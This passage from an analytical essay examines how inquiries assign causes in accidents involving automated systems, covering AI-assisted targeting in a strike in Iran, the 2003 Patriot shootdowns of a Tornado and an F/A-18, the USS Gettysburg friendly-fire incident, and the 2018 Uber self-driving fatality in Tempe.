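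Later reporting gave AI a larger role. According to Outlook India, the Pentagon's investigators attributed the strike partly to the military's reliance on AI in targeting and partly to outdated intelligence and satellite images. Relying on AI is human behavior, so this finding is compatible with most of what Semafor's sources said.

The headlines make the two accounts look further apart than they are. IBTimes UK blames the AI system in its headline, but its summary lists reliance on that system as one of three factors. Articles like these mostly relay other outlets' reporting, much of it apparently Bloomberg's, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Incident databases also differ. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that Maven's recommendations contributed, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* describes the system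 only as "reportedly implicated."

EconoTimes reports that the UN mission cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That legal conclusion need not settle how much the software contributed. *Minab Revisited* (2026), from Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes Orenstein's argument that approving a strike on a fixed site like this one without current, verified intelligence is itself a violation. If he is right, commanders can't excuse themselves by pointing to an old database or to Maven.

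David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human could have approved it whether the cause was an AI error, bad data or weak human checks. Approval also doesn't show that anyone properly checked the decision.

Maven's involvement is by itself weak evidence that it caused the mistaken identification, because the platform supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran mentioned in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. Planners using older tools could have taken the same outdated entry from the same list, so on present evidence Maven was probably not a but-for cause of the error.

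The test may give a different result for the strike. If planners could have attacked only a tenth as many targets in a day, they might not have reached this one, or might have had longer to check it. In that case, Maven's speed was a contributing factor even if the software never mistook a school for a base. The answer depends largely on the site's priority, because planners might have chosen a Revolutionary Guard compound near the top of the list for the first day even without Maven.

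## Listing causes without ranking them: the Patriot shootdowns

Leaked accounts of the Minab inquiry list several causes without saying which mattered most. A British board of inquiry did the same publicly in 2004, after a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado over Kuwait and killed its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot, an air and missile defense system, tracks objects by radar and classifies them by computer. The computer had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile.

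### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Just before midnight GMT on March 22, 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF board's findings, describes what happened next:

1. The pilot began his descent toward Ali Al Salem air base. This gave the aircraft a flight profile that met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world.
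2. The battery queried the Tornado's IFF and got no reply. Patriot's computer treated silence as one sign of a hostile missile.
3. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, and hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

Two of the IFF system's five modes mattered here. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.

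The Tornado's Mode 4 had passed a ground check before the engines started. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault either. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and learned that some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. It ruled out the navigator having switched the IFF off.

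The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had no data link to show them the wider air traffic. The board thought a crew with a better view of the air traffic would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The time available to the crew is uncertain. Hawley (2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time since the track appeared and the time since the computer classified it as a missile. The difference affects how much anyone could reasonably expect of the crew, because a minute might be enough to radio the neighboring battery, while ten seconds is barely enough to read the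 screen.

### Eight factors and the organizations behind them

The board gave the "immediate cause" as a Patriot missile destroying the aircraft, then listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. The published summary doesn't assign the factors to organizations, so the last column below is inferred from its descriptions.

| Contributory factor | What the board found | Who could have changed it |
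|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat | US Army and Patriot's developers |
| Rules of engagement | They did not prevent self-defense fire at a misclassified friendly aircraft | US-led coalition command |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | US Army |
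| Autonomous operation | Missing equipment cut the crew off from the wider picture | US Army |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes | US Army and whoever distributed the codes |
| Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the crew didn't know about | RAF and its equipment suppliers |
| Routing and airspace control | The return procedures took no account of where the Patriots were | US-led air operations center, which included RAF officers, and the land command in charge of the Patriots |
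| Orders and instructions | Guidance for aircraft without working IFF was misleading | Unclear, but probably the RAF or coalition air planners |

The evidence doesn't support all eight equally. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch, so the missing IFF reply passes the but-for test. The decision to fire early probably passes too, because the board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Narrower classification criteria would probably also have saved the aircraft. These findings support the British coroner who later called the deaths "entirely avoidable," since correcting any one of the three faults would probably have prevented them.

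That is the opposite of the overdetermination in the hospital example. When every fault in a group is necessary, the but-for test can't rank them, and the Shapley calculation gives them equal shares. So the board had a reasonable case for leaving these three unranked.

The case for listing the missing Mode 1 codes is much weaker. The codes would have mattered only if the Tornado's IFF fault was confined to Mode 4, because a power failure that disabled the whole system would also have kept it from answering a Mode 1 query. The board said that the codes' absence increased the probability of the accident, which fits ICAO's definition of a contributing factor, but a reader can't tell from the list how much less certain this factor is.

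The list also omits connections between its entries, which an AcciMap would show as arrows. The board believed that the battery's isolation might have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes, so one missing shipment of equipment may have led to two of the eight factors.

### Central Command's single cause

*'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (The Register, May 14, 2004) quoted the British defense minister Ivor Caplin as saying that "no single cause was to blame." The same day, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that, after an investigation, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's transponder, the part of the IFF that replies to queries. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

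The two inquiries agreed that the IFF was silent and that the crew had followed the rules. But Central Command named only one technical cause, and it was the only factor on the British list that was clearly the RAF's responsibility. Central Command's announcement mentioned the procedures and rules of engagement only to clear the crew, while the RAF board included some of those rules among the factors. Whoever wrote a bad rule is still partly responsible for the result, even if the crew that followed it is blameless.

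US Army investigators were harsher in private. Hawley quotes a classified report in which an Army board criticized Patriot training for "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation. The public statement therefore gives a poor idea of what the Army had concluded about the causes.

### The wider American inquiries

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the whole war. It considered the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles: crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. It also found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

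- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly," as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that this known weakness had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair.
- Air defense systems shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone."
- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and operators learned to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

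Given the IFF finding, the failure that Central Command cited in one British aircraft looks less like bad luck. The Pentagon had seen such failures for years and still used a classifier that treated a missing IFF response as suspicious.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war's 30 days, and Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles. The board described this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy, although it is closer to 4,600 to 1. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by this much, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. According to Hawley, two of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the same two errors look rare, at about one in 20,000.

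Neither figure is the classifier's true error rate, because many flights never came near a Patriot and crews may have caught some mistakes before firing. Still, a developer could truthfully advertise the smaller figure while a commander faced the risk reflected in the larger one.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, looked further back. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, had asked for help with what he saw as operators' "absolute trust in automation." Vane already had reports on the details of the shootdowns, but he wanted to know how the Army had reached the point where they were almost inevitable.

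Hawley's team found that designers had automated much of the work without establishing what operators would still have to do or whether they could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but later software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem and crews' training didn't cover it. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its users adopted a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

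These findings make the operators' automation bias look more like something the Army had taught them than a personal failing. Hawley also faults his own profession. He reviewed 20 years of human-factors assessments and found that earlier specialists had missed the big problems or had let others dismiss them as training issues to fix later, and most of those were never fixed.

Hawley had reason to favor this explanation, because it bore out a warning about automation he had made in an unpublished 1992 paper. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But because he wrote it before the shootdowns, he is less open to the charge of hindsight than most accident analysts.

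### The F/A-18 shot down in April

On April 2, 2003, eleven days after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary of its inquiry. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings. Two Patriot batteries and a command center mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The summary didn't explain why all three made this mistake.

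Hawley's explanation begins after the Tornado shootdown, when commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, so the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

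This fits another detail from Central Command's summary, which found that proper procedures for obtaining launch status "were violated," according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's unofficial copy of an NBC story. But Central Command said the batteries detected the aircraft and misjudged it, whereas in Hawley's account the track came from interference and the aircraft was simply in the wrong place. If he is right, the batteries' agreement may have done very little to confirm the track, because the same interference could have misled both.

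The commanders' precaution against another mistaken launch contributed to the next one. It gave people a chance to intervene, but it also gave a routine order the same effect as "fire." An inquiry that proposes one repair for each factor can miss this kind of problem unless investigators also check how the repairs will work together.

Investigators disagreed about the officer's responsibility. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold the soldiers responsible.

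### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each can point to the others, and it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The RAF board's list is clearly open to this criticism, because the US Army could correctly point to the silent IFF, the RAF to the broad classification criteria, and the air planners to the missing communications equipment. Some of the wording makes this easier. For example, the summary blames "a breakdown in planning and communication" without saying whose planning it was.

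The main argument for leaving causes unranked is that a ranking can mislead people more than a list. Central Command chose a single cause, which directed attention to one aircraft and away from the Army's training and software. The evidence may also be too weak to support a ranking. The Defense Science Board noted that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

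Defenders also argue that every item on a list produces its own recommendation, so each organization gets work to do even if none gets the main blame. The published British recommendations support this only in part. The board made 12, of which the Ministry of Defence published five, along with three more from the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry:

| Factors | Published recommendations |
|---|---|
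| Tornado's IFF | Study how it fails; make the cockpit warning cover every failure; check every aircraft's IFF after takeoff |
| Routing and airspace control | Coordinate planning and operations more closely; review how the air and land commands work together |
| The five Patriot factors | Send the full report to the American investigators; have British liaison officers follow up on US actions |
| Orders and instructions | None specifically |

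The remaining published recommendation was to use the report in Britain's review of lessons from the war. Seven of the board's 12 recommendations are unpublished, and some may fill these gaps. But the RAF had no power to rewrite Patriot's software or retrain American crews, so it could do little more than pass on its findings and ask what the Americans had done. Listing causes so that each one can be repaired works best when the inquiry has authority over everyone on the list.

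The board could have left all eight factors unranked and still named the organization that needed to deal with each. That would have answered much of the many-hands objection without requiring doubtful claims about which factor mattered most.

### Which repairs followed

In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said that the British recommendations were "currently being implemented." This is evidence that the ministry intended to carry them out, but it doesn't establish whether it finished doing so or whether every Tornado got a better cockpit warning.

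The American record is clearer, largely because Hawley kept following it. The fastest change was to the rules of engagement. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. This made another mistaken launch less likely, but it also weakened the defense against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before a unit can get approval to fire. Hawley thought the change had effectively removed Patriot from combat, though luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

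The Army also tested new software and a new coordination center, because it had come to doubt that two people in a van should conduct engagements alone. During training and testing in 2005 and 2006, Hawley and his colleagues found that mistaken shootdowns and similar near-misses were "all-too-frequent" in the exercises. An Army evaluation concluded that the new software required more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. But the request to release the software mostly left out these human problems.

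By 2017 the Army had increased oversight of firing decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it hadn't made the courses much longer, and its personnel system still moved people out of the job before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

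So the defenders of unranked lists are partly right about the Patriot case, because the inquiries led to changes well beyond the Tornado's transponder. The Army made changes it could introduce by order or add to an existing course, but it largely avoided those that would have disrupted careers and training schedules.

The main American remedy is also open to some doubt. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Hawley supports better human control, but he came to believe that people are very poor at monitoring a system that usually works. He wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

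### The cruiser Gettysburg

More than two decades later, the US Navy investigated a shootdown that involved many of the same factors. Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi forces. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The other missile passed just behind its target.

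The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the technical faults described in the Navy's report. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the people on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been deteriorating for weeks. Air Force Times adds that the network went down for about three hours that evening, but was back more than two hours before the shootdown.

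The report's findings about the crew and its preparation were just as serious. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first report of friendly fire, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop shooting for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's strike group and had taken no part in planning that night's airstrikes. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days.

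Unlike the RAF board, the Navy's investigators blamed one person, the ship's captain, most heavily. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, and acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him.

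The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), listed three contributing factors: a lack of integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" (the crew didn't challenge mistakes strongly enough), and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. It mentioned neither the captain's decision nor any technical fault.

The Navy was willing to name equipment as a cause elsewhere in the same press release, where it attributed the loss of two other F/A-18s mainly to a brake failure and a broken part in the carrier's arresting gear. Navy officials also discussed the Gettysburg's IFF problem with reporters that day, so secrecy isn't a convincing explanation either. They said that the software fault had affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies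 in Aegis, the combat system on such ships. They also described 15 new training initiatives.

The spending reflects the price of repairs, so it doesn't prove that the software mattered more than the training. But a reader who saw only the summary wouldn't know that the software needed repair. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures had contributed, then described the failures of the IFF and the radar a few paragraphs later.

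The Navy's inquiry did better than the RAF's in one respect, because a senior officer acknowledged his own part in the failure. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote in his endorsement that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the strike group's equipment problems and lack of practice. The problem of many hands makes such an admission unlikely when a failure has many contributors.

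What happened to anyone else is less clear because the Navy removed names and punishments from the published report. Air Force Times writes that the captain was relieved of his post in January 2025, but The Washington Times (2025) notes that he had finished a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report doesn't show whether the Navy fired him for cause.

Early official statements about such incidents can be unreliable too. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses for the loss of three F-15Es that March, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relayed reports suggesting that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, while the investigation was still open. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reported that in December 2026,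 after an American aircraft shot down a US F-16, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting." In the Tornado case, the new term would describe the Patriot crew's mistake but not the silent IFF, the only fault that Central Command had blamed in 2004.

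## Naming one probable cause: the Uber fatality

Unlike the RAF board, which left its eight factors unranked, the NTSB ranks causes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the agency ranked one person's inattention first.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her. Uber had fitted the car with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

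### The last six seconds

This timeline combines the NTSB's table of data from the driving system with its analysis of video from a camera inside the car.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | None | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
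| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software recognizes an emergency and delays braking |
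| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous locations and predicted its path from the type of object alone. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and treated an unknown object as stationary. As a result, it never detected that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road.

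The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber expected them to. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorized dummies as jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The sensors detected Herzberg in time and the system reported no failures, so the more serious fault was in how Uber had designed the software to behave.

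### The missing brakes

Once the software recognized an emergency, Uber's design made it wait one second before braking hard, without alerting the operator. Uber added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over.

After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

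The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules increased the impact speed. If the car had braked at the software's limit of 0.71 g as soon as it recognized the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been about 30 mph.

Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

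Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research in Britain re-created the crash on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. By December 2018 Uber had also resolved the technical obstacles by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

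Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until the fall of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice a hazard or remind her to pay attention.

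### What Vasquez was doing

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez looked down toward the bottom of the center console 34 percent of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. According to streaming records, her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that she was distracted by her personal phone, although the camera's angle kept the phone out of view.

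Vasquez gave a different account. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet and that her personal phone was in her purse, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

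The video shows Vasquez putting a phone in the bottom of the console before the drive, which fits the NTSB's account better. The difference between the accounts matters because Uber would bear more of the responsibility if its own messages had distracted her. She pleaded guilty, so no trial tested either account.

There is less dispute about whether the driver could have prevented the crash. Investigators who visited at the same hour found the road much better lit than the car's video suggests. Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site would have stopped the car in time.

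### Three tiers of cause

The NTSB arranged the causes as follows:

| Tier | What the NTSB named |
|---|---|
| Probable cause | Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip |
| Contributing factors | Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture |
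| Further contributing factors | Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing |

As with the Tornado, the but-for test doesn't produce this order, because it can't rank faults that all pass it. An attentive operator or better software would probably have prevented the crash. When Uber simulated it with the September 2018 version of its software, the car detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the crash too, and so would Herzberg's use of a crosswalk.

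The NTSB doesn't explain in its report how it chose the order. Vasquez was the last person who could have prevented the crash, and she had broken a rule. Carro and Lagnado reviewed experiments showing that people tend to blame someone in that position.

The statement of causes also doesn't mention that the car had failed to recognize a pedestrian, or that Uber had restricted its own system's braking and switched off Volvo's. The report criticizes all of this in its findings, but the statement covers it only with the phrase "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures."

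The statement also omits the city of Tempe and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, although two of the six recommendations were for NHTSA. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, along with signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Investigators couldn't determine how Herzberg had reached the median, so the evidence that the bricks contributed is weak.

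### A typical lapse

The NTSB found that prolonged distraction like Vasquez's is "a typical effect" of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. The report cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when those failures are rare. Making a driving system more reliable can therefore make its human monitor more likely to miss the failures that remain.

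This finding is hard to reconcile with putting Vasquez first. If her lapse was typical, replacing her with another operator would have left much of the danger. Uber's own records suggest it was typical. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Managers seldom checked the videos, and usually only after someone reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017.

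Complacency is only a partial explanation, though. The television show started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. That is different from gradually losing concentration during a dull drive. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which may have convinced her that watching a show was safe, but Uber banned phone use and she had received weeks of training.

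The NTSB's findings are consistent if "probable cause" means the last failure before the harm and the contributing factors explain why it happened. But most readers will probably assume that the cause listed first is the most important. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead emphasized Uber's safety culture when he opened the meeting on the crash. He called the actions of the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem," according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

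The board then adopted the probable cause without amendment, as the law firm Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019) notes. METRO Magazine's headline, *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019), is closer to Sumwalt's remarks than to the official cause.

### Landsberg's statement

Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, agreed with the report but attached his own statement. He refused to call the crash an accident, because everything about it had been predictable except the exact time and place.

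His best point is that Uber's managers had become complacent too. He wrote "Automation complacency!" once about Vasquez and again about the company's decision to remove the second operator when testing seemed to be going well. The system's good record had led both the operator and her employer to relax, which makes the boundary between the first two tiers look less clear than in the official statement.

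Landsberg was also blunt about Herzberg, whose blood contained about ten times the therapeutic dose of methamphetamine. He acknowledged that some readers might see this as blaming the victim, but argued that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety. He cited figures showing that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 percent happen between intersections. Although these figures give pedestrians good reason to be careful, they give developers even more reason to design for careless pedestrians.

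### The legal aftermath

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing program soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The settlement meant no court had to divide the damages between Uber and anyone else. The NTSB's report would not have been admissible in such a case.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In a letter dated March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back. The NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture more than eight months later. Like an acquittal, the county attorney's decision is weak evidence about what caused the crash.

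In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that her lawyer blamed Uber for leaving her without a second employee in the car and said this made a crash a matter of time. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only," to watch the road. Both arguments are sound, but the court could sentence only Vasquez because she was the only defendant.

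### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB's recommendations didn't follow its ranking of causes. It addressed four of the six to NHTSA and Arizona, and only one to Uber. It didn't recommend harsher discipline for operators, although several recommendations were for plans to keep them attentive.

Uber had made most of its changes before the report came out. It put two people back in each car, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also cut its testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The NTSB asked it to finish building a formal safety management system, which Uber expected to take until 2024. But in December 2020 Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora.

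Governments were slower to act. When the NTSB issued its report in November 2019, Arizona hadn't tightened its rules, so other developers could still test there as Uber had. According to Nation Thailand, NHTSA said it would review the recommendations, and NTSB board member Jennifer Homendy complained that federal policy relied on words like "should" and "encourage" instead of "shall." In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes. But the NTSB had asked for mandatory safety reports from developers testing or planning to test, and crash reports come too late to serve the same purpose.

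Pennsylvania, which had no part in the crash, responded sooner. Under its July 2018 guidance, companies that test above 25 mph should use a second operator or provide enhanced training. Members of the task force behind the guidance told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person near an automated system can protect its reputation by absorbing the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone." Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. She thinks people blame the human because they assume that whoever is nominally in charge still has as much control as they did before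 automation took over much of the work.

The Tempe case fits this description. Uber restricted its own emergency braking, switched off Volvo's, removed the second operator and rarely checked the cameras. Each decision made safety depend more on Vasquez, who was the only one prosecuted. The first alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when she could do almost nothing. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation.

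The reply is that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds and working brakes, so nobody needed to respond instantly. Elish's idea applies best to people who had little control, such as someone who must correct a machine without seeing what it is doing. But Vasquez could see the road through the windshield, and her job was to watch it.

This reply establishes that Vasquez was at fault, but not that she alone should be punished. Uber knew that its system was unfinished and had caught other operators using phones. The NTSB avoided the worst version of the problem by directing most of its criticism at Uber, so the criminal case is a much better example of a moral crumple zone than the investigation.

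### How the NTSB worded other cases

The NTSB has also investigated crashes involving partial automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The wording of its probable cause findings has varied in these cases.

| Crash | What the NTSB put first | What it concluded about the system or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Culver City, California, 2018 | Driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, and the design of Tesla's Autopilot | The design let the driver stop paying attention |
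| Tesla, Mountain View, California, 2018 | Autopilot steering the car out of its lane, and a distracted driver's failure to respond | Ineffective driver monitoring contributed |
| Tesla, Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 | A truck driver's failure to yield, and the Tesla driver's inattention | Autopilot's design and Tesla's failure to limit its use contributed |
| Ford, San Antonio, Texas, 2024 | A distracted driver who relied too much on automation | Driver monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction |
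| Ford, Philadelphia, 2024 | An alcohol-impaired driver's failure to respond to stopped vehicles | Same weakness in driver monitoring |

The Culver City report came out a few months before the Tempe report and included the system's design in the probable cause. In the Mountain View case, the NTSB named the machine's action before the driver's. Its format therefore allowed it to name Uber's software alongside Vasquez. The NTSB may have treated the cases differently because Vasquez was a trained employee with explicit orders to watch the road, while the Tesla drivers were customers. But Uber also had more control over her working conditions than Tesla had over its customers' driving.

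The NTSB also listed NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check manufacturers' safeguards as a contributing factor in the Delray Beach crash. The NTSB had criticized NHTSA in the Tempe report too, but did not list the agency among the causes.

The Ford cars were using BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving, and the two crashes killed three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes. In San Antonio, the driver received two alerts to watch the road in the 30 seconds before impact, according to CarComplaints' *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. Collision Repair Mag's *ADAS Oversight* reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

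An alert is therefore not enough if a driver can ignore it. The NTSB also objected that Ford let drivers use BlueCruise at excessive speeds and with automatic emergency braking off, according to Reuters reporter David Shepardson. Automatic emergency braking was also off in the Tempe crash, but Uber had switched it off itself, while Ford left the choice to the driver. Ford pointed out that one driver had been drinking and said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

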